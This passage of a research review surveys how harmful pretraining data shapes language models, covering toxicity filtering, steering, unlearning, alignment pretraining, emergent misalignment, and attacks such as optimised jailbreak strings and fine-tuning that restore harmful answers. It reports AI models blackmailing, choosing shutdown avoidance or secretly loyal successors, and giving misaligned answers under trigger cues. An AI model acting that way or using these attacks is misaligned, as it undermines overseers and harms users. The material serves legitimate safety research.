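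The explanations had to be good ones. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Anthropic therefore supplied both the reasons and the model that put them into words. That is easier to defend here than in the case of the postcard, because Anthropic has the authority to say how its product should act, but not what happened in Duluth, and it has published the document for others to criticise.

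The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave well, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. In one experiment, training on a large collection of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

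These results support the idea behind the moral lessons in *Safety Pretraining*, that reasons can carry over to situations where examples alone do not. They are less informative about keeping harmful content, because most of the new material showed good conduct with reasons, and no experiment compared a harmful document with and without a correction. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why the methods work. The models also had not completely adopted the values they were taught, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

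## Whether recognising harm requires having seen it

Rewriting the Duluth caption for schoolchildren keeps the original wording away from the model, just as filtering it out would. Some researchers think a model needs to read such wording. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To recognise a harm well, a model must read examples of it during pretraining.
2. Reading those examples also makes the model more likely to reproduce the harm.
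3. Developers can suppress reproduction after pretraining.
4. Exposing the model to the harm is therefore worth the cost.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta explains that it left toxic text in its models' pretraining data to help them with later tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and to avoid accidentally filtering out some groups of people. Meta observed that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples in safety training, but warned that the base models would need further safety work before anyone used them.

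### Detection after filtering

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. They scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 using Perspective, an automatic scorer of online comments, and removed documents above a chosen score. They then fine-tuned each model to detect hateful or offensive text, and separately measured how much toxic text it produced. The table shows how results for a large collection of web pages differ from those of a model trained without this filter.

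| Documents removed | Text kept | Detection | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Stricter filters reduced toxic output far more than they weakened detection. Most of the detection loss under the strictest filter came from a deliberately difficult set of hate speech examples, where the score on the last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the two easier datasets fell by less than two points. Removing the least toxic pages instead gave the best detection, and Longpre and colleagues recommend this reversed filter to developers who mainly want a detector.

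The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, and training on less text may make a model worse at many tasks, but this is unlikely to fully explain the drop in detection. When the researchers instead removed pages that a quality classifier rated poorly, keeping only 46% of the text, detection improved by 1.8%. High-quality text can still be toxic. In a second collection, books were the most toxic source and among the best written, and leaving them out reduced both detection and toxic output. A novel may teach a model more about an insult than a forum post does, because it also describes who uses the insult and how others react, but the experiment does not test this.

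All of these models were fine-tuned on labelled examples of toxic text. The experiment therefore compares models pretrained on plenty of toxic text with models that got most of their exposure to it later. It supports the claim that early exposure helps with hard cases, but not the claim that a model without early exposure can't recognise harm at all.

Larger models may partly make up for having seen less harmful text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher models, tested whether models given 20 labelled comments in the prompt could judge whether new ones were toxic. The smaller models did no better than chance. The largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored about 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Longpre and colleagues list Gopher among the models whose developers filtered out toxic text, so a large filtered model can recognise some toxicity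 with only a few examples. It still did much worse than classifiers built for the task, and the result does not show how much filtering lowered its score.

Recognising a whole subject seems to require less exposure. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, researchers removed medical text from pretraining as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then trained probes to tell medical words from others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

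The researchers also trained the largest models to refuse medical questions. A model that had read documents with the medical tokens blanked out refused twice as many of these questions as the unfiltered model, and almost never refused ordinary ones. Removing whole documents worked badly because the model then refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

The researchers suspect that a filtered model detects medical text simply by its unfamiliar words. In line with this, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. Toxic posts consist mostly of words that appeared many times in the model's training data in harmless settings, which may be why filtering hurts the detection of toxicity more than the detection of medicine.

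### Training on 4chan

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests the whole argument in one experiment. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4, the collection of web pages that Longpre and colleagues also used, in a version cleaned of most toxic text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestrained and often hateful discussions. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. Every model saw the same amount of clean text, so having less of it cannot explain any difference. They trained each model twice, on between 20 and 26 billion tokens.

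The models then answered yes or no to whether a statement was toxic. The statements came from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 groups that often face abuse, including ethnic and sexual minorities. Accuracy improved steadily as the share of 4chan data rose. General knowledge hardly changed, with MMLU scores between 31.2% and 32.8%.

Probes also detected toxicity better in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model. The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, a small component that relates a word to the words before it. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, but more of the probes were highly accurate.

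The results of another check were less encouraging. The researchers listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's internal representation of toxicity, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the other. The other model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay". A model that associates the names of groups with toxicity could correctly flag abusive statements about those groups but also flag statements that defend them.

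Exposure also made the models more abusive, as the argument predicts. On ToxiGen prompts, the average toxicity of their output, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 41.4 for the clean model to 49.5 for the model trained on 10% 4chan data. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings likely to draw out abuse, it rose from 31.2 to 46.1. The clean model also produced toxic text, so cleaning the data had not removed the tendency.

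Image generators behave similarly. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained without unsafe images still gave unsafe results about 16% of the time, and this rose to about 20% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe. Tripling the size of the model made little difference. Nudity and sexual content in the results increased strongly with exposure, while hate and self-harm content barely increased. The effect of exposure in one category may therefore be a poor guide to its effect in another.

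### Suppressing what the models learned

The researchers next tried to make the 4chan models less toxic, mainly by steering. They chose 30 attention heads and found the direction in each head's activity that best separated toxic from harmless text. As the model wrote, they shifted the heads' activity away from the toxic side, using weak, medium or strong steering.

| Steering | Clean model: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
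|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Weak steering was enough to make the 4chan model much less toxic than the clean one. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text and is a rough guide to fluency. At a loss of 2.60, the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens. Weak steering hardly changes that number, but strong steering raises it to about 25 tokens for the 4chan model.

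The fairest comparison is between models that are about equally fluent. The 4chan model with medium steering has nearly the same loss as the clean model with strong steering. Its ToxiGen score is less than half the clean model's, but the clean model does slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan model's advantage on both tests therefore holds with light steering but partly disappears with stronger steering.

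With steering, toxicity fell as 4chan's share of the data grew to 10%, then rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. The researchers do not explain the rise, and they recommend that developers find the best share by experiment.

Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, produced a similar pattern. This method is closer to how developers train commercial assistants.

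| Share of 4chan | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

These results are stronger than the steering figures in one respect, because fluency is almost the same in every row. Exposure helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, where the ToxiGen score was 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the one with 10% 4chan data. The benefit of exposure seems to depend on a method that shows the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

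The researchers also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, adding an optimised string of characters to each. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the one with 10% 4chan. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. That 15-request difference could easily be chance. The 4chan model also writes worst under strong steering, so some attacks may have failed because its answers were poor.

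### Entanglement

To explain why a model that has read more abuse would be easier to steer away from it, the researchers start from the idea that a model represents each feature of a text, such as toxicity or slang, as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Pushing the model away from toxicity then also moves it along any direction that overlaps with toxicity. If the directions for toxicity and slang overlap by 0.5, a push of 10 units against toxicity also shifts slang by 5.

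The entanglement of feature *i* is its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature *j*

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the feature's direction. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 when two arrows are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line. The sign doesn't matter in the formula because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

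For example, if the lines of three features in a plane are evenly spaced, they meet at 60 degrees and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines move to within 20 degrees of each other and the third sits as far from both as it can, the third feature's entanglement falls to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94. One feature can therefore become easier to steer at the expense of others, and the researchers propose that this happens to toxicity when a model is trained on more toxic text.

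With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the most entangled feature cannot have a value below

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

The researchers tested the idea on a tiny model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which the lower bound is √(8 / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Reaching it would require all 12 lines to meet at the same angle, but at most six lines can do so in four dimensions. An arrangement with a maximum of 0.5 does exist.

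The tiny model learned from sequences generated by three simple random processes, each responsible for four of the features. When one process supplied little of the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. Training had therefore left the model well above the bound.

It is less certain that the same thing happens in a language model. The 1-billion-parameter models have 1,024 dimensions, which puts the lower bound at only about 0.03, however many features there are. Lack of room alone therefore forces much less overlap than in the tiny model. The researchers also didn't directly measure how entangled toxicity is in the larger models. They relied on the probes being more accurate, which fits the explanation but could have other causes.

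The fluency figures also fit the theory poorly. Steering against a less entangled feature should raise the loss less. Weak steering raised the loss equally in both models, but medium and strong steering raised it about twice as much in the 4chan model as in the clean one. The same setting may push the two models by different amounts, which would weaken this objection. Preference training worked without any steering, however, so the practical result does not depend on the theory.

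### Small models and an extreme forum

A model with 1 billion parameters that scores 32% on MMLU, not far above guessing, is much less capable than a commercial assistant. Larger models may learn the concept of toxicity from the little toxic text that a filter misses, so adding more would help them less. Or they may make better use of the extra examples. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

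4chan is an unusual source because its posts have a recognisable style, which the models may have learned to identify along with the abuse. Steering a model away from that style could be easier than steering it away from polite prejudice in a newspaper column. The proportion of 4chan data was also unrealistically high, since Mendu and colleagues found that only a few per cent of web pages were toxic. A developer who skips filtering would end up closer to the 5% model, for which preference training gave a smaller benefit.

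The argument may also apply only to tendencies, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, since filtering did work against dangerous biology.

Suppression is least dependable when anyone can download the model. A user can leave out the steering, as with Maini and colleagues' steered decoding, and the 4chan model is then the more toxic of the two. Preference training changes the model's parameters, but the researchers cite earlier work in which it bypassed the source of toxic output without removing it, and others could bring the toxicity back.

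Orgad and colleagues suppressed harmful content more deeply in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers, then set the most important ones to zero unless ordinary tasks also relied on them. This changed at most 0.001% of the parameters, which is 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then produced far less harmful content, even when the researchers prevented them from refusing, but they could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

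This supports the claim that developers can reduce reproduction without losing recognition. Side effects included more refusals of harmless questions about money. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though some resembled dangerous advice without containing anything usable. The researchers did not control what the models had read during pretraining, so the result does not show that the models needed exposure to recognise harm.

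### Reading without learning to write

The argument assumes that a model cannot learn to recognise harmful content without also learning to reproduce it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to teach recognition alone. They left toxic sentences in the training documents but, unlike in ordinary pretraining, did not train the model to predict them. The model still used those sentences as context when predicting the harmless text that followed. If one forum user posts an insult and a moderator replies with a ban, the model learns to predict the ban without being trained to generate the insult.

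They started with a 1-billion-parameter model that had nearly finished training on filtered text. They then trained it on another 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training on these posts improved the model's recognition of toxicity but made its output considerably more toxic. The new method improved recognition more and had a much smaller effect on the output. A variant that penalised the model for predicting the most toxic sentences also worked, but made it worse at predicting harmless Reddit text.

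The best evidence that exposure matters comes from one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. When they trained a model on only the harmless sentences from the same posts, it did not get better at recognising toxic comments. The model apparently had to read the abuse itself, not just other text from Reddit. But the harmless sentences were mostly ordinary conversation, so the comparison does not show what a model could learn from text that explains abuse.

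The method relies on a classifier to find the toxic sentences, and the model learns to write any that the classifier misses. It also doesn't offer much privacy. In a second experiment, the researchers taught models facts about invented authors without training them to predict the authors' names. The models gave a name in only 4% of answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training, but they still answered many questions in which the user supplied the name, as someone asking about the man with the old debts would.

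### Descriptions instead of examples

People can learn to spot a scam from a leaflet without receiving one. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) asked three models to classify posts using written definitions of hate speech, with no examples. They assembled the definitions from parts, such as a list of the characteristics that hate speech targets or a note that it can include irony and coded language.

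Whether a definition helped depended on the model. On a set of specially written test sentences, the best definition raised Flan-T5's score from 72.2 to 76.3 out of 100 and Mistral's from 78.6 to 81.7. Llama 3 scored 84.8 without a definition and at most 80.1 with one. Parts of a definition sometimes reduced specific kinds of mistakes. When the definition explained that some offensive statements are not hate speech, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless sentences fell from 34.8% to 23.3%.

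Llama 3 was the most accurate of the three, but it misclassified 94% of the sentences written to oppose hate speech, such as one that quotes "I hate gay people" and calls anyone who says it a bigot. Any abuse in its training data had not enabled it to distinguish quoting hate speech from using it. Learning that distinction may depend more on training with replies and criticism than on training with more abuse.

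Melis and colleagues could not control what their models had already read, and Flan-T5's developers had fine-tuned it on other hate speech data, so the definitions may only have helped the models apply what they had learned from examples. Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages made small models less likely to comply with harmful requests, but refusing such requests is a different ability from recognising abuse. A direct test would train one model on hate speech and another on the same amount of writing about hate speech, and compare how well they recognise abuse that neither has read.

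## Why knowledge and tendencies respond differently

The 4chan experiment suggests that developers should keep some harmful text in the training data, while the biology experiment suggests removing it. After filtering, O'Brien and colleagues' models had little dangerous knowledge and were slow to learn it. But when Maini and colleagues trained a model on only the safest web pages, it complied with more harmful requests than a model trained on everything.

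### Precise facts and general habits

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results concern different kinds of harm. Maini and colleagues and the 4chan researchers had argued that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of tendencies, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, but not of knowledge.

In their view, knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. Some of their test questions are about what researchers observed in a particular kind of experiment. A model can't work that out from general reading, so it won't know the answer if the few papers that report it are missing from its training data.

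A tendency doesn't depend on such details. A model can learn enough about people from novels, arguments and news reports to write an insult, and complying with a harmful request takes the same habit of answering questions that makes an assistant useful. Filtering out everything that contributes to these tendencies would not leave a working model.

The researchers present this explanation as speculation. They note that another team, working with models of up to 500 million parameters, reached similar conclusions about filtering knowledge.

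### Attacking the filtered models again

O'Brien and colleagues tested the part about tendencies on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content.

The attacks included fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers, and few-shot prompting, which places several such exchanges in the prompt before the real request. The researchers also tried optimised strings of characters and direct changes to the models' internal activity. A judge model then graded the answers to 250 new requests for refusal, correctness and specificity, so an answer that agreed to help but gave useless instructions earned a low grade.

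The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, but much more vulnerable to few-shot prompting. Both models resisted the other attacks fairly well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful requests, protected both models. Training them to give plausible but wrong instructions offered little protection.

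The fine-tuning attack took 1,218 steps, while the filtered biology models withstood 10,000, but the two results are hard to compare because the experiments used different model sizes, filters and tests. The few-shot result is more informative. The examples in the prompt supplied some of what the filter had removed, much as a scientific abstract did for the biology models, but the unfiltered model resisted the same examples better. That fits the idea that exposure to harmful content helps a model refuse, although the result comes from a single pair of small models.

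### Reading about badly behaved AIs

A better test would apply two filters of similar size to the same kind of model, one aimed at knowledge and the other at a tendency. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It tested whether reading about AI systems that behave badly makes a language model behave worse. Its models had the same design and size as those in the biology experiment and learned from the same main collection of web pages. Its filter removed text about AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This was 9.3% of the main collection, compared with 8.4% for the biology filter.

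The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

Tice and colleagues trained two further models on unfiltered text with about 1% of invented documents added. The documents described AI systems facing such situations and choosing the bad action in one set and the good action in the other. They included research papers, news articles and science fiction. For each of 2,671 questions, there were thousands of documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 questions had none, which let the researchers test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

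The table gives the share of bad choices before and after identical post-training. In the last two columns, the prompt also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Before: main questions | Before: held-out questions | After: main questions | After: held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
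| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples only in about the last tenth | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Filtering reduced bad choices from 45% to 31% on the main questions and from 40% to 22% on the held-out ones. A filter can therefore shift a tendency, as Longpre and colleagues had already found with toxic output. But adding good examples reduced bad choices much further, to 9% and 6%, even though the training data still contained all the discouraging text about AI. Combining filtering with the good examples made only a small difference after post-training.

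The first column needs some caution because guessing between two options gives 50%. The unfiltered model scored near that level, and the model with bad examples throughout scored 51%, which is no different from guessing. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position. That bias pushes the score towards 50%, so part of the filter's apparent benefit may come from answers that depend less on position. The results are clearer for a model that was trained on bad examples only near the end. It chose badly 67% of the time, and 60% on situations that the documents had not covered.

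The good examples also had an advantage because language models wrote them to match the main questions. The held-out results show that the model learned more than the answers to those questions, but both sets of questions came from writing about AI safety and had the same form. Tice and colleagues also tried broader material. They used classic fiction rewritten to include kindly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it reduced bad choices far less than the targeted documents did. Including good examples throughout pretraining also lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to 45%.

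Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers the bad action, rejects it and explains why. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in such situations. The comparison therefore gives some support to keeping harmful content with an explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the good choice.

### When bad examples helped

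After post-training, the model that had read bad examples throughout chose badly 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model and 28% for the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the 4chan experiment.

Late exposure complicates this explanation, because models given the bad examples only near the end finished with more bad choices than the unfiltered model. But post-training also improved those models a good deal. It cut the rate of bad choices by 25 percentage points for the late model in the table and by 30 for the model with bad examples throughout, compared with 11 for the unfiltered model. Exposure may have made correction easier in both cases, and the late model may have finished worse because it started with a much higher rate.

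The model with bad examples throughout began to behave better during the last stage of pretraining, even though it was still receiving them at the same rate. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this, but they trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of it. A developer would be rash to add stories of treacherous AI systems based on one model, especially when good examples gave better results.

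### Refusals and values

Researchers disagree about when to add good examples. Tice and colleagues found that when they added them in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the finished model chose badly 9.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as when they added them throughout.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that an early start mattered for some behaviour. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of their training documents. In each comment, an assistant uses a written set of values to respond to the text it has just read. The comments covered every document that a safety classifier rated as harmful, and an equal amount of harmless text. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

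After the same post-training, models trained on text with comments resisted disguised harmful requests better than models trained on plain or filtered text, even when the comments were added only at the end. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, however, comments helped only if they started early, when they reduced risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with plain pretraining. Tice and colleagues' questions were closer to their training material than these dilemmas were, which may explain why the two teams disagree about timing.

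Minder and colleagues then disabled the internal direction that models use to refuse requests. Refusals fell sharply in every version, but the models with early comments still made better choices in the dilemmas than the others. Training can therefore affect at least two kinds of tendency separately: whether a model refuses a request, and what it prefers when it could choose either option. The 4chan experiment and the retest of Maini and colleagues' models measured abuse and compliance, so their results may not apply to a model's preferences.

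### Bad behaviour without bad documents

If a tendency can arise without harmful documents, even a perfect filter should leave some of it behind. *No Safe Dose* tested this with image generators. The researchers removed every training image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, which was 14.7% of the collection. The resulting model still produced unsafe images for 13.6% of the test prompts, most of which were written to elicit them. With ordinary prompts, models produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, regardless of how many unsafe images they had trained on.

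The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to unsafe results 20.6% of the time in a collection of about 8 million, and 26.2% of the time in a collection of 1 million. A developer could therefore weaken this tendency either by adding safe images or by removing unsafe ones. Adding safe material would be a poor defence against dangerous knowledge, because the dangerous instructions would still be in the collection.

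Some tendencies pass between models through text that contains no trace of them. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased text on unrelated subjects. Training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and the effect was almost as large when the text contradicted the preference. A filter that checks the wording for a trait would miss this kind of transfer. So far, though, the evidence for it is limited to pairs of the same model, and a preference for dolphins is harmless.

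*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a related problem, in which fine-tuning on examples that were appropriate in their original context leads to discriminatory or unsafe answers. Checking each example separately may not prevent this.

### Where the account of knowledge is weaker

Other experiments support the claim that developers can withhold knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing medical text from the training data worked better as models grew. For the largest model, it reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of about 7,000.

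But withheld knowledge can be restored. Maiwald and colleagues restored what their filtered protein models had lost, and they estimate that one run of the attack on the filtered biology models would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text.

Their results also show that filtering can have different effects within a subject. Removing viral proteins from the training data greatly weakened the largest model's predictions about mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered model may already have been poor at predicting mutations in that family, or it may have learned the relevant patterns from other proteins. Either way, a developer can't assume that removing the documents on a subject will remove the ability.

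### How models represent facts and abuse

A model may also represent knowledge and tendencies differently. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that developers need different unlearning methods for dangerous facts and toxic language.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. Earlier studies found that models recall facts in a fairly orderly way. In a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France", information about Paris is strongest at the word "Paris" in the earlier layers, and the last word becomes important in the later ones. Post-training leaves this arrangement largely intact. Toxic output depends more on the later layers.

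Atil and colleagues trained probes to detect toxicity at different layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. The direction that marked toxic text changed from layer to layer, and most pairs of directions had a similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical. Within a layer, the signal was spread over many dimensions. A developer therefore probably could not remove toxicity by changing a single layer or a few units.

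They first tried to remove toxicity with a version of RMU, the method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a forbidden subject. Toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then designed a forget term that acts on nine layers at once:

Forget = Σᵢ (hᵢ · pᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is the model's representation of a toxic text at layer *i*, the list of numbers it has computed there by the end of the text, and pᵢ is the direction that the probe found for toxicity in that layer. Their dot product measures how far the representation points towards toxicity. The term adds the squares of these products, so products of 3, −2 and 1 in three layers would give 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Pushing the representation far in the opposite direction also makes the term large. It reaches zero only when the representation is at right angles to the toxic direction in every chosen layer.

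This method reduced toxicity by 6–24% across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines low toxicity with general knowledge, Llama's score rose from 0.34 to 0.43, but the other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03. The best weight for retaining other abilities ranged from 0.41 on one model to 78 on another, so settings that work on one model may fail on another.

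For dangerous knowledge, a modified version of RMU kept the random target but measured distance from it differently. It beat the older versions on three models. On Llama, the combined score fell to zero, which happens when a model's general knowledge is no better than guessing.

These experiments show that a method designed for facts can fail on toxicity. They give less support to the claim that the two goals need different methods, because Atil and colleagues did not report trying the toxicity method on dangerous knowledge. That method uses trained probes and several layers, either of which might also help with facts. On Llama, changing one or two layers had little effect on toxicity, while changing three or more usually worked better. Atil and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the toxicity back.

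### When a harm involves both

Many harms combine knowledge with a tendency. A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether a skilled writer could produce the harmful text without ever having read anything like it. That writer could easily compose an insult but could not work out a laboratory method. Fraud scripts, propaganda and Holocaust denial fall in between.

Fraudulent phone calls rely heavily on ordinary techniques, such as a polite manner, a sense of urgency and a plausible reason to act, all of which a model can learn from customer service and fiction. A filter might withhold more specialised details, such as which payments a bank can't reverse, but banks publish these to warn customers. A warning that callers may ask you to move your savings to a "safe account" protects people and also outlines the scammer's script.

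In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in an invented world of drugs and their effects. They counted the statement that drug B leads to heart failure as a safety warning, but counted naming drug B to someone who wanted to cause heart failure as harmful. They trained small models on different versions of the data and taught all of them to refuse harmful requests. They then tried to get around the refusals by writing the first word of the answer themselves, or by fine-tuning the models on harmless data.

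| Pretraining data | Harmful answers when researchers began the answer | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed, warnings kept | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten to stress the danger | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements and warnings removed | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Harmful statements removed, safety labels added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

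The models that had read only the warnings could reverse them to produce fraud scripts. Removing the warnings too prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. The best compromise was to insert a short label after each passage marking it as safe or unsafe, which kept accuracy at 75%. The experiment's setting is far simpler than real fraud, and the models had only 135 million parameters. Still, the results show why a filter that removes fraud scripts but keeps the warnings may not prevent a model from writing a script.

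Propaganda depends even less on rare information. Repetition, scapegoating and false choices appear in advertising and political speeches as well as in textbooks about propaganda. Filtering out the textbooks would probably do little to stop a model from using these techniques, and it would remove some of the clearest explanations of how to spot them. Training on examples of an assistant explaining a technique but declining to use it against a group seems more promising, given Tice and colleagues' results, though their experiment did not cover propaganda.

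Holocaust denial has more specific content. Deniers rely on a stock of recurring claims, including pseudo-technical arguments about the gas chambers, and a model that was never trained on those claims would be less able to repeat them. The claims are false, but they resemble knowledge because they are precise and can be traced to particular texts. The willingness to cast doubt on an atrocity, however, is a tendency, which a model could learn from arguments about other events and then apply to the Holocaust. Filtering Holocaust denial out of the training data might therefore make a model's denial less detailed without making the model less willing to produce it.

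Such a filter would also have to keep the histories and court judgments that quote deniers to refute them, a distinction that Mendu and colleagues' classifier often missed. A model trained without these texts would be worse at answering a user who asks whether one of the deniers' claims is true.

Tests for these mixed harms need to measure willingness and ability separately, as the grading in O'Brien and colleagues' retest did. For a fraud script, the test could record whether the model refused and whether the script would be likely to deceive someone. For Holocaust denial, a better measure of ability than factual accuracy would be whether readers who know little about the Holocaust become less sure of the facts, since a text can be entirely false and still persuade. But such an experiment would risk misleading its participants.

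## Whether the context stays attached

An assistant that explains a propaganda technique but declines to use it has to connect the technique with the reasons against it. Training a model on both together doesn't guarantee that it will make this connection. It may learn the technique without the reasons, or learn from the surrounding explanation that using the technique is acceptable. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments, many of them on bad code.

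### Insecure code for a class

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. In the training examples, users had not asked for security flaws and the assistant did not mention them. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This newly discovered effect is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and an open-weight coding model.

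Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests in which users asked for the flaws and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure programming. These models did not appear to become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested, as Marks and colleagues later did, that supplying flawed code on request does not indicate malice.

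In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited the teaching data with a different test. The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and a judge model scores the answers. They put each question inside a message about preparing materials for a class, which also said that the answer would contain no intentional errors and was for legitimate purposes only.

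GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this message, averaged over seven training runs, and almost never without it. When the message contained a question about gender roles, one answer was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the message, so the message alone was not the cause.

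GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with 0.3% misaligned answers under the same message. The teaching frame therefore seems to have worked well on GPT-4o but only partly on GPT-4.1. In GPT-4.1, it kept the bad behaviour out of ordinary conversation, but mentioning a class could bring the behaviour back, even on subjects unrelated to code. The model reacted to the test message's resemblance to the training requests, although the message contained no request for a bad answer.

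### Mixing in good examples

Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well in standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its bad training data. They also found it without any frame. In some experiments, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and in others they trained on the code first and the conversations afterwards. An instruction to format the answer as Python code triggered the bad behavior.

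| Training data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
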